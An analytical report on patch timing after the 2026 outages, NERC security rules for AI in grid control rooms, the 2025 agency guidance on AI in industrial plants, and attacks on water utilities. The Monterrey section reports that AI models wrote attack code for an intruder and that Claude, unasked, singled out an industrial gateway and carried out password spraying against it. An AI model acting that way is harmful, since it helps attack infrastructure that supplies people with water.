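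The rush to patch is a plausible explanation for the NSA's outage but a poor one for the FAA's. It might have contributed indirectly to others if overworked engineers had less time to test their changes. The *Observer* article argues that the same people now have to install security fixes, finish existing projects and build new AI systems, often with no one deciding which comes first. It acknowledges that it is not based on inside knowledge of any of the outages. The cluster may also have been partly bad luck, since large organisations often have outages and nobody has shown how unusual it is for seven to make the news in six days.

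### More flaws and more patches

It is easier to show that the number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities in November 2026, compared with 63 in November 2025. VulnCheck, a security research firm, counts more than 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

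Even if each fix is very unlikely to break anything, the risk adds up. Suppose each fix independently has a one in 10,000 chance of stopping a particular system. With 63 fixes, the chance of at least one failure is 0.6%, and with 1,235 it is almost 12%. No single computer needs all of Microsoft's fixes, and the company tests many of them together, so the real increase in risk is probably smaller.

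Most vulnerabilities never lead to an attack. VulnCheck knows of attacks using 1,363 of those published in 2026, or about 1.4%. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, put the historical rate at 5% or 6% in an interview for AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the danger has fallen, because attackers have had less time to use recent discoveries, some attacks go unnoticed, and AI may be finding many flaws that are of little use to an attacker. Daniel said that some reported flaws are not real and others are in software that never touches the internet.

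An organisation could therefore leave most flaws for later if it knew which ones attackers would choose. Daniel warned that attackers now need hours or days to exploit a flaw, down from months. Large companies can no longer test every patch as thoroughly as they once did. He advised small organisations without technical staff to accept their suppliers' updates as fast as they can.

A patched system may also need another patch soon. By 23 October the PHP project had disclosed a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions. According to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Critical Security Flaws Affecting All Supported Versions* (2026), the fix was due on 19 November, two days after the NSA's network failed, and the developers rated the most serious flaw in that release critical, although it affected only unusual configurations.

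### When to install a patch

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) proposed a way to choose when to install a patch. A new patch is riskiest on the day it comes out. As other people install it, they discover its faults and the developer corrects them, so the chance of a bad patch falls. Meanwhile, attackers learn to exploit the flaw it fixes, and the danger to an unpatched system grows. In this model, an administrator should install the patch once doing so has a lower expected cost than leaving the system unpatched.

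A simplified version adds up the losses for each possible waiting time:

Expected loss = chance that the patch fails × length of the outage + chance of an intrusion while waiting × length of the disruption it causes

Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of causing a three-day outage if installed today, but a 1% chance if installed in a week, after other users have found most of its faults. A public website left unpatched for that week has a 2% chance of an intrusion that would cause a 20-day outage. For an isolated network, the chance of such an intrusion is 0.2%.

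| Choice | Loss from a bad patch | Loss from an intrusion | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch either system now | 5% × 3 = 0.15 days | None | 0.15 days |
| Wait a week with the public website | 1% × 3 = 0.03 days | 2% × 20 = 0.40 days | 0.43 days |
| Wait a week with the isolated network | 1% × 3 = 0.03 days | 0.2% × 20 = 0.04 days | 0.07 days |

The owner of the website should patch at once, while the operator of the isolated network should wait. Patching at once becomes the better choice when the chance of an intrusion during the week reaches 0.6%. Few organisations can estimate a probability that precisely, but most know which of their systems are exposed to the internet, and that is often enough to decide which to patch first. Some organisations, such as power companies in North America, have less freedom to wait because they face a legal deadline.

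A short test can be better than either choice. Suppose the website's owner tests the patch for a day on a copy of the system, which cuts the chance of an outage from 5% to 2%. If the 2% risk of an intrusion is spread evenly over the week, the expected loss is about 0.12 days, slightly less than from patching at once. But if half the risk falls on the first day, the expected loss rises to 0.26 days and the test is no longer worthwhile. The second assumption is more realistic for a public website, because attempts against PHP rose sharply within hours of the announcement.

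Disconnecting the website for the whole week would certainly mean seven days without service. That would be justified only if the chance of an intrusion were more than about 35%, or if an intrusion would do much more damage than 20 days' disruption. An organisation that can install the patch in two hours has a much better case for going offline until it has done so.

The main weakness of these calculations is that they measure every loss in days of service. That works for a public timetable but not for a store of secrets, which an intruder can copy without interrupting service. In the example of the isolated network, waiting is better only if an intrusion would do less harm than 60 days without service. An intelligence agency might well consider the theft of its files worse than that, and would then be right to patch at once despite the low chance of an attack.

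### Whether the NSA paid too much

Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so the people sending millions of hostile requests to public websites probably could not reach NSANet. CISA's advice to start with internet-facing systems would also have left it among the last systems to be patched. But isolation gives little protection against an insider like Linwei Ding, because the flaws let anyone who can reach a vulnerable server take control of it without a password. On a closed network, that includes every employee and contractor with a connection, even those who are not supposed to see everything stored there.

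The outage does not prove that installing the patch was excessive security, because the agency had to decide before it knew the result. To use invented numbers, suppose the failure cost 10,000 employees a day's work each, worth $600 per person, for a total of $6 million. If the patch had a 5% chance of causing such a failure, its expected cost was $300,000. If it also lowered the chance of a serious theft of secrets by 0.2 percentage points, installing it was worthwhile if such a theft would cost more than $150 million. A large theft from an intelligence agency could easily do that much harm.

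There is more reason to think that the agency patched badly. If it was installing the October fixes, it had almost four weeks to test them on a copy of the network, and other users had as long to report faults. That makes it doubtful that haste was the problem, unless the agency spent those weeks on more exposed systems and hurried through the rest. The disruption continued into a second day, so staff apparently had no quick way to restore the previous version, or tried one that did not work. They could have patched one part of the "network of networks" and waited for it to restart before starting on the next.

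None of this proves that the NSA was negligent. It may have tested the patch thoroughly and hit a fault that appeared only when its whole workforce was using the network. It may also have been unable to patch the network in parts if they all depended on the same login system. The NSA was probably right to install the patch, but it probably did not prepare well enough for the restart. The judgement about its preparation could change if the agency published what it had tested and why its systems failed to start. Cloudflare published both within a day of its outage in 2025. The NSA cannot be expected to publish as much detail, but it could give a full account to the congressional committees that oversee it.

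## Security rules for the North American power grid

Mandatory standards limit how long companies that run the North American power grid may take to deal with patches, dismissed staff and changes to their computers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, develops these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and US regulators approved the first version in 2008. The standards have no separate rules for AI, so a company that wants an AI tool in its control room has to work out how rules written for other equipment apply to it.

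### Who has to comply

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, must approve each standard before it becomes binding on the owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. NERC and its regional partners check compliance, and FERC can also audit companies and enforce the standards itself. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) estimated that the standards apply to about 1,673 US organisations. They generally cover a power plant connected at 100 kilovolts or more if it has a generator rated above 20 megavolt-amperes or a combined rating above 75, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. They do not cover most local distribution networks.

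Each operator grades its control systems as high, medium or low impact, depending on how much their failure or misuse would harm the grid. The control centres that balance supply and demand over large regions are high impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation is at least medium impact, and smaller ones are usually low. Most of the detailed duties apply only to high and medium impact systems.

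Operators sometimes rate themselves too low. Ampyx Cyber reports that FERC's 2026 audits found outside companies and affiliates controlling several operators' power plants from one place. Each operator had rated itself low, but together the plants met the medium criteria. The same could happen with an AI supplier. If its software ran eight separately owned 200-megawatt plants, a single fault or intrusion could affect 1,600 megawatts, although each owner would count only 200.

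Four duties matter most for AI. The table gives the time limits in the versions in force in November 2026.

| Duty | Standard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review security patches | CIP-007-6 | Review new patches at least every 35 days, then install them or write a dated plan to reduce the risk within another 35 |
| Remove access after a dismissal | CIP-004-7 | 24 hours for remote access and unescorted entry, the end of the next day for protected information, and 30 days for remaining accounts on high impact systems |
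| Record configuration changes | CIP-010-4 | Approve the change, then update the record within 30 days of completing it |
| Protect information about control systems | CIP-011-3 | No fixed limit, but the operator needs a documented method |

### A request for a cloud-hosted model

Suppose a high impact control centre wants to rent a model that runs on a supplier's cloud servers. The model would forecast the next day's electricity demand (load) and advise operators in real time, for example on which generator to start when a power line fails. The supplier would retrain it every month. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes both better forecasts and real-time recommendations as uses of machine learning.

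The control centre first has to decide whether the standards cover the model. They cover a computer if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, even if it has a backup. They probably don't cover a model that produces tomorrow's forecast, because staff have hours to notice a bad forecast and replace it. A model that gives real-time advice is probably covered if operators rely on it. Staff are least likely to check every recommendation when three lines fail at once, which would weaken any argument that their checks exempt the model.

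If the standards cover the model, hosting it in the cloud is almost impossible. They do not prohibit it, but the operator must be able to prove compliance for every computer involved. Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the standards, explains in Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* that a cloud provider cannot supply the evidence for the more than 100 requirements and sub-requirements that apply to high and medium impact systems. An operator can show an auditor the server in its own locked room, but a cloud provider may move the same work between machines several times a day and will not open its buildings to every customer's auditor.

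The practical solution is for the control centre to rent the forecasting model and run the advisory model on its own servers. It would spend more on equipment, but it would still have real-time advice if the cloud service or the internet connection failed.

### Sending data to the supplier

The supplier needs data to train the forecasting model. The standards protect information that could help someone break into or disrupt a control system, such as a diagram of the control network with its addresses. Past demand and weather records are not normally protected, so the control centre can send them to the supplier without applying these rules. The advisory model may need more sensitive data about how equipment is connected, which is another reason to keep it on site.

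If the control centre sends protected information to a supplier, it must document how it protects that information in storage, in transit and in use. It must also authorise the people who can obtain and read it. Encryption makes this easier for storage, because if the control centre keeps the key, the supplier's staff may hold the files without being able to read them. But training a model on the data normally requires decrypting them, so some of the supplier's engineers might be able to read them. The control centre would then have to authorise those engineers or show that the supplier's system prevents them from reading the data.

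According to Energy Central, the cloud can already be used in at least two ways, for software that handles protected information and for low impact control centres. Alrich knew of only a few examples of either and blamed this on a lack of guidance from NERC.

### Controlling who can reach the model

Anyone with remote access or unescorted entry to the advisory model's servers needs authorisation, training and a background check covering seven years of criminal history. Opexus also checked seven years of history, so it missed the Akhter brothers' convictions.

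The 24-hour limit would also have been too long to stop their sabotage, but the standard requires an operator to begin removing access as soon as it dismisses someone. Both duties are harder to meet when the person works for a supplier, because the control centre may not learn of the dismissal for days. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before the dismissal. The control centre then needs to record when the person was dismissed and when their access was removed.

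These rules are written for human users. An AI tool may have its own account, but it cannot attend training and has no criminal record to check. According to Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, FERC's auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the standards cover. The tools were generally under control, but operators managed their access differently. A cautious control centre would make a named employee responsible for the tool's account and limit the account to the files that the model needs. It should also treat anyone who can question the model as having access to any information the model can reveal.

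### Reviewing patches

The two 35-day periods give an operator up to 70 days to install a patch. An operator that finished a review on 20 October 2026, the day before the urgent PHP fixes came out, could have waited until 29 December to install them and still complied. With a dated plan, it could have waited longer. Since attackers tried to exploit the flaws within hours, complying with the standard would not have protected an exposed system. An operator can patch sooner, and the limit mainly prevents it from forgetting a patch.

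The limit also allows a patch-timing calculation like the one described for the NSA. An operator that finds waiting safer can delay a patch, but its staff must write and keep a plan for reducing the danger in the meantime.

The supplier of the cloud forecasting service would patch its own servers, possibly faster than the control centre could. If the standards covered the service, the control centre would need evidence of each review, even though it could not see the servers. Monthly retraining is a security patch only if it closes a security flaw.

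### Recording a model that changes every month

CIP-010-4 requires operators to keep a baseline record of each covered system's operating system, installed software, custom programs, open network ports and security patches. The operator must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and check that the change has not weakened the security controls. On high impact systems, the operator must also test the change before making it. These rules work well for a server that stays the same for months.

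It is unclear how the duty applies to retraining, which changes the model's weights but may leave every item in the baseline unchanged. A supplier can therefore change how a tool behaves without the utility's change process detecting it, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out. If the control centre instead treats the weights as custom software, each retraining requires approval, a test and an updated record. Staff have 30 days to update the record, so a new version could arrive just as they finish documenting the previous one.

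The stricter reading is safer and need not cost much. If approval and testing take 20 hours a month at $85 an hour, the average labour cost in FERC's estimates, the control centre would spend $20,400 a year. It could test the old and new versions on last year's most difficult days and keep the old one in case the new one fails. The delay may be a bigger problem than the labour cost. If testing takes a week, operators use last month's model for an extra week, which matters little in a quiet month but could be important if a large data centre has just connected to the grid.

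The control centre could not run this test if the supplier updated all its customers on the same day, so the contract has to let the centre keep its current version. The same right is worth requiring for the forecasting service, even though the standards probably do not cover it.

An update can also add functions. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* discusses which updates should make an operator reconsider its access approvals or the system's impact rating. Retraining on another month of data should not prompt this review, but a new version that can read more files or change settings should, as should a forecasting service that starts to recommend immediate action.

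### What NERC and the regulators have published about AI

NERC has written more about the advantages of AI than about how to apply its standards to AI. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy after the October 2023 executive order on AI, focuses on how AI could help keep the grid reliable. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) considers the broader question of whether the existing standards give enough basic protection against new risks, but like the comments, it doesn't change what operators must do.

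The closest thing to official guidance on AI access is the audit report that FERC's staff released on 13 October 2026. It refers to AI as "super intelligence". It recommends some practices that the standards do not require, and operators can ignore those.

State regulators have done less. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) found that by August no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, though Arizona's had opened an inquiry and planned a workshop for October. The article, written for power generators, warns that operators may struggle to meet the rules on access and changes when a model is updated often or runs with little human supervision. It also raises the unsettled question of whether an operator faces the same penalties when an AI system's decision breaks a reliability rule as when a person's does.

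### Revising the standards for virtual and cloud systems

Virtualization lets one physical computer run several "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer. Engineers can copy a virtual machine, move it to other hardware or replace it within minutes. Until recently, the standards were largely designed for physical devices inside a fixed perimeter, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

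In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve 11 revised standards. FERC proposed to do so in September 2025 and gave final approval on 19 March 2026. The new versions define virtual machines and shared hardware, allow security designs that do not depend on a perimeter, and permit ways of tracking changes other than a fixed baseline. Operators may keep their existing designs. The revision would make it easier for the invented control centre to run the advisory model on dedicated virtual machines, but it leaves unclear whether new weights count as a change.

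Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date the new standards become mandatory, which appears to be a quarter too early. They take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be 1 July 2028. Operators can adopt them sooner on one of three dates, the earliest being 26 November 2026. Even so, they become mandatory about four years after NERC's request, and virtualization was already an old technology when NERC made it.

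The revision does not solve the cloud problem. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services in the same order, but FERC replied that they were outside the order's scope. NERC has a separate project for cloud services and was still collecting comments on it in the summer of 2024. NERC explains that one reason for the project is that better tools for detecting attacks are available through cloud services, so rules that keep operators out of the cloud can also leave them less protected.

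The drafting team had finished its first review of possible requirements by August 2025, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team* (2025). It has since published drafts of several CIP-100 series standards for informal comment. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*, the drafts impose no duties yet, and a formal comment period and voting were expected later in 2026. NERC's members would then have to approve the standards, FERC would have to review them, and operators would need time to prepare. If FERC's review and the operators' preparation took as long as they did for the virtualization standards, the rules would not be mandatory before 2030.

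### The operators' complaint about cost and delay

In Energy Central's *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”*, Alrich argued that the team drafting the cloud rules had taken on so many tasks that it would probably never finish. In January 2026, he wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities still could not run grid control systems in the cloud without risking violations of many requirements.

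Utilities also complained to FERC about exceptions. Some equipment, such as satellite clocks and the panels that control doors, cannot do everything the standards require. Under the existing rules, an operator has to apply for an exception and show how it will otherwise reduce the risk. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents US electric companies, said that operators need fresh approval even to add another device of the same kind with the same precautions, such as a new door panel in a newly secured area. It argued that these approvals can delay security improvements. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, called the process long and burdensome.

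NERC proposed to let operators decide for themselves when a system could not meet a requirement. FERC agreed that operators should not need approval in advance, but it did not want to learn about exceptions only from occasional audits. It also noted that NERC's documents did not expressly require operators to take other precautions instead. NERC must now set criteria for exceptions, collect a report from each operator that uses one, and send FERC anonymous totals every year. This is a reasonable compromise, since a report takes an engineer an hour or two, while waiting for permission could leave a system unprotected for weeks.

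The published cost estimates cover mostly paperwork. FERC expects about 400 operators to spend 577 hours each updating their documents for the virtualization standards, at a cost of $49,045 per operator and $19.6 million in total. It concluded that the change would not significantly burden small companies, partly because adopting virtualization is optional. On the same day, FERC (2026) strengthened the rules for low impact systems. It estimated that this would cost each of 406 small operators $33,938, with $19,000 for putting the measures in place and the rest for paperwork.

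Complying with the standards as a whole takes 833,369 hours of paperwork a year and costs $64.4 million, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a FERC notice. That averages about $43,000 for each of the 1,492 organisations in the estimate. The average is a poor guide to the costs of a small wind farm or of a large utility with dozens of control systems, which probably pays far more. The estimate also excludes equipment, lost working time and AI tools that operators decided not to buy. The complaint about delay is therefore better documented than the complaint about cost.

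### Whether the rules have prevented harm

FERC's staff concluded from its 2026 audits that most operators follow most of the rules. It had reached the same conclusion in 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). But an operator with perfect records can still suffer an intrusion, and violations can continue for years without consequences. The 2026 audits found that one company had run a plant above the size threshold for more than a year before registering it.

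After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, NERC reported no effects on the grid, according to a headline in RTO Insider. The requirement to test changes on high impact systems may have helped. It is just as possible that few control systems ran the software, or that staff coped without the crashed computers. One accident without damage is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

No published study appears to estimate how many attacks or outages the standards have prevented. Whether they are worth the money depends on that number and on the full cost of compliance. If a regional blackout would cost $5 billion, the $64.4 million spent on paperwork is worthwhile if the standards lower the yearly chance of one by 1.3 percentage points. If the full cost of compliance is ten times as high, they would have to lower it by 13 points, which is hard to believe unless attacks that could cause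 such a blackout are common. The standards also prevent smaller harms, so the required reductions would be smaller than these.

Some of the duties are easy to defend without such a study. An operator must know what software it runs to tell whether a new flaw affects it, and removing a dismissed engineer's access takes very little effort. The benefit of proving more than 100 separate points about a cloud server is much less clear, particularly if the alternative is an older machine that the operator maintains badly.

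NERC could study the effects of its security rules by comparing generation control centres just above and just below the 1,500 megawatt threshold. Only those above it have to meet the medium impact rules, but the two groups are probably similar in other ways. NERC could compare how often intruders get into each group and how long repairs take. Both groups would have to report incidents in the same way, and serious intrusions may be too rare to give a clear answer, but the repair times would still show how much the rules delay repairs.

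## The 2025 guidance from nine agencies on AI in industrial control systems

The binding standards for the North American power grid contain no separate rules for AI. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other security agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They give reasons for their advice but no measurements of how well it works. Attacks on water utilities in Mexico and the United States in 2026 provide a partial test, although the attackers are not known to have targeted an AI system in either country.

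### The layers of an industrial plant

The agencies use the Purdue model to describe where AI runs in a plant. The model divides the plant's computers into levels, from the lowest, which control machinery, to the highest, which handle business operations.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, motors and valves | Sensors supply the data for training models |
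| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that each run a machine or process | Small pre-trained models flag abnormal readings or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and software for watching and controlling one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including a database of past readings called a historian | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
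| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office systems for planning, analysis and administration | Language models and agents improve office work, and other models search IT and OT data for threats |

In a waterworks, for example, a pressure sensor at level 0 sends its readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at level 1, which speeds up a pump when the pressure falls. At level 2 an operator watches the pressure on the screen of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system and can change the target. The historian at level 3 stores the readings, and a manager at level 4 uses them to plan next year's budget.

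The level largely determines how much time people have to catch a mistake. A planner may have weeks to notice a bad forecast at level 4, while a bad command at level 1 can move a valve in a fraction of a second. The levels also help with security. If data can pass between neighbouring levels only through a checkpoint, an intruder on an office laptop has to get through several barriers to reach a pump.

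### Whether the plant needs AI at all

The agencies advise operators to first check whether an established tool already does the job. An AI system may need extra hardware, software and security equipment, and the operator needs staff who can maintain them. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) tells operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The generator example in the guidance shows how an operator might write down its requirements. Besides 30 days' warning of a failure and 25% less downtime, the invented operator wants to cut maintenance costs by 15% and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It has to protect the collected data in storage and in transit, and log who reads or changes them. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must come with enough context for staff to act on them. Data collection must stay within 80% of the network's bandwidth.

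The bandwidth limit is meant to keep the AI system's data from crowding out the commands that run the plant, but its wording is ambiguous. Suppose the network can carry 100 megabits per second and control traffic uses 30. If the limit applies to all traffic, which is the safer reading, the AI system can use another 50. If it applies only to the AI system's data, the AI system could use 80, and the total of 110 would overload the network.

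Under that interpretation, data from 100 vibration sensors would fit but data from 200 would not, if each sensor takes 20,000 16-bit readings a second. One hundred such sensors produce 32 megabits per second, and 200 produce 64. A small computer beside the sensors could instead reduce each minute's readings to a few averages and peaks. Sending those would take almost no bandwidth, but they might leave out a detail that the model needs.

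The example also requires processing in near-real time, which seems unnecessary for a warning 30 days ahead. One transfer a night would probably be enough.

The only risk included in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. An operator should also count the failures that the model misses, especially if staff inspect the generator less often because they trust the model. The example also does not compare the model with a simpler tool, though the agencies recommend such a comparison. Suppose generator failures cost a plant $200,000 a year in lost production and maintenance costs another $200,000. Meeting the targets of 25% and 15% would save $80,000. If the AI system costs $60,000 a year, the net saving is $20,000. An ordinary vibration alarm that costs $10,000 and achieves half the savings would be the better purchase, with a net saving of $30,000.

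### Why most alarms can be false

The agencies tell operators to compare how many false alarms they expect with how often real faults occur. Even an accurate model will produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose the generator model makes 1,000 checks, and a fault is developing during two of them. If the model detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks on healthy equipment, it will produce about 50 false alarms and about two correct ones.

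Real alarms = 2 × 95% = 1.9

False alarms = 998 × 5% = 49.9

Share of alarms that are real = 1.9 / (1.9 + 49.9) = 3.7%

About one alarm in 27 is real. If an engineer spends half an hour on each alarm, the alarms from the 1,000 checks take her about 26 hours, almost all of it on healthy equipment. She may then give less attention to a real alarm.

Better detection would hardly help. If a model caught every fault but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one in 26 alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more. At a rate of 0.5%, with 95% detection, more than one alarm in four would be real.

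The agencies also suggest training staff to check the model against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or what they can see and hear. If a second instrument had the same error rates as the model, and staff acted only when both gave an alarm, about 42% of the joint alarms would be real. But the share of faults that staff miss would rise from 5% to almost 10%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a hot day could cause errors in both.

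### Sending data out without a way back in

In a push-based architecture, the control network sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing access to the network. The agencies prefer this design because a permanent connection would give anyone who broke into the AI system or its supplier a route to the plant's machinery.

The historian could send the day's generator readings every night to a server between the plant and office networks. The AI system would collect them from there and might recommend replacing a bearing within three weeks. A maintenance planner would read the recommendation and order the work in the usual way. The operator could enforce the restriction with a link that has a transmitter but no receiver on the plant's side.

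This works well for advice that can wait a day, but not for a model that has to adjust a pump every few seconds. Such a model needs a connection back into the control system or has to run inside it. Some vendors now build AI into their controllers, and these products may need an internet connection, which would undo the separation. The agencies therefore advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without constant internet access and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

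A one-way link also does not protect the data after they leave. Network diagrams and descriptions of the safety systems stay useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading normally loses its value quickly, but the agencies point out that a model trained on such readings may retain traces of them. An operator can avoid sending any data out by running the model on its own premises.

### Human approval and fail-safes

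The agencies distinguish AI systems that only make recommendations from those that change how the plant runs. Engineers can review a recommendation like any other proposed change. When an AI system acts directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved. They suggest requiring human intervention when, for instance, a reading crosses a safety threshold.

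An operator often cannot approve every action. A system that adjusts a pump every ten seconds makes 360 changes an hour. A more practical rule might let the system change the pump's speed by up to 5% and require approval for anything larger. A lower limit is safer but saves less energy. Approval also adds little protection if the operator sees only the data that misled the AI system.

A fail-safe returns a process to a safe state, or to manual or conventional control, when a component fails. The agencies want operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system can perform before the plant switches to conventional automation, and to make sure their emergency plans include instructions for bypassing the AI system.

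This can make a large difference to availability. Suppose a plant whose conventional controls are available 99.9% of the time adds an AI component that is available 99% of the time. If the plant cannot run without the component, its availability falls to 98.9%, and yearly downtime rises from about 9 hours to about 96. If the plant can return to conventional control, and the switch works 95% of the time, yearly downtime is about 13 hours.

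The operator has to keep the old controls working and make sure that staff can use them. If 12 staff each practise manual operation for four hours every quarter, at $60 an hour, the training costs $11,520 a year. That is a small amount to spend on protecting a city's water supply, though a plant with no spare staff may struggle to find the time.

### Keeping language models out of safety decisions

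The agencies write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in a plant. An operator who believed a false answer might damage equipment or run it in unsafe conditions. A model is also hard to certify as part of a safety system if engineers cannot trace its reasoning. Even if newer models make fewer mistakes, an operator would still need evidence of how they behave in rare emergencies.

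It is harder to say what counts as making a decision. Suppose 40 alarms go off and a language model summarises them but leaves out a gas leak. The operator formally decides what to do, but her decision depends on what the summary includes. A cautious plant manager would keep the original alarms on the screen in order of urgency and use the model for work that can wait, such as drafting the incident report.

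### What the guidance offers against insiders

The guidance has no section on insiders, but some of its general measures would help against them. The agencies advise operators to control who can read or change plant data, guard against data poisoning and use software that looks for unusual user behaviour. They also recommend recording the AI system's inputs and outputs, and logging its actions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the system or an employee had changed a setting.

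These measures work best against someone who exceeds their authority. An engineer whose job is to set the alarm thresholds, however, could raise them until the model never gave a warning, and the log would show an authorised change. Requiring a second person to approve threshold changes would help, and it would cause little delay because staff rarely need to make them in an emergency. Logs help only if someone reads them, as Google's slow discovery of Linwei Ding's uploads showed.

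### The costs that the agencies acknowledge

The agencies warn that using AI in a plant has drawbacks, including false alarms, slower recovery from faults, lost manual skills and a more complex system overall. Much of the older equipment lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs, which can raise maintenance costs. Running a model in the cloud can also delay data.

The agencies do not estimate any of these costs, or the cost of following their own advice. An operator that followed all of it would test the AI system on separate equipment, log everything it did, regularly hire people to attack it and review its performance with the supplier. A large electricity company could spread this work over many plants, but a town with two waterworks employees could not, and would often do better to follow the agencies' first piece of advice and manage without AI.

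### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, which investigated the wider campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to help investigate the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files and other traces of the intrusion.

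The attacker used AI as a tool, and no published account mentions an AI system at the utility. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the office network, write attack software and move between computers. One program was 17,000 lines long. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reported that Claude identified a gateway between the office network and the industrial systems as a valuable target, though the attacker had not specifically told it to look for such systems. Claude then recommended and carried out password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems.

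This is limited evidence for separating networks, because the intruder could apparently reach the gateway's login from the office network, and accounts of the attack credit only the passwords with stopping it. In a strict push-based design, the gateway would have sent data out without accepting logins from the office side, so the intruder would have had no password to guess. WaterWorld reports that Dragos urged utilities to adopt both separation and strong authentication. Dragos sells products for protecting industrial networks, but its advice is sound here because either measure can fail.

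Dragos also concluded that current AI models do not give attackers new abilities against industrial equipment, but can make that equipment more visible to someone already inside the office network. Some plants may have been safe partly because such intruders did not recognise an industrial gateway, and those plants can no longer rely on that.

### The 2026 attacks on American water controllers

In the United States, attackers could reach internet-connected controllers directly, without crossing an office network. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning from seven US bodies first issued on 7 April, describes attacks on such controllers in the water and energy sectors and in local government. The attackers tampered with the files that hold a controller's program and falsified the data on operators'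 screens. In a few cases they disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

A larger wave followed in late July. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and put one treatment plant out of service for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Three days later, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states. The attackers had reached two older series of Rockwell Automation controllers over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so operators could not monitor or control the connected equipment. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

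Accounts of the harm differ. On 30 July, CISA (2026) said that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Minnesota officials said that drinking water there remained safe, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that in August CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems and said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The agency may have meant disruption on a regional or national scale, but people who had to boil their water would probably consider that significant.

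The official notices of 30 July did not attribute the attacks to anyone. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), and Mondaq's article mentions two Iran-linked groups that claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. The US homeland security secretary told Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers and their supporters had increasingly targeted water and four other sectors, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The testimony is consistent with the officials' suspicion but does not prove who carried out the July attacks.

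### How the advice holds up against the water attacks

None of the notices describes an AI system as a target, so the attacks cannot show how often AI makes a plant easier to break into. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that an operator knows every connection to its equipment. Many of the controllers were attached directly to cellular modems, so a utility could have completely separated its office and control networks and still had a level 1 controller exposed to the internet. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed modems that appear in no records and that routine scans miss. The supplier of an AI maintenance service can create the same weakness by installing a modem to collect vibration data.

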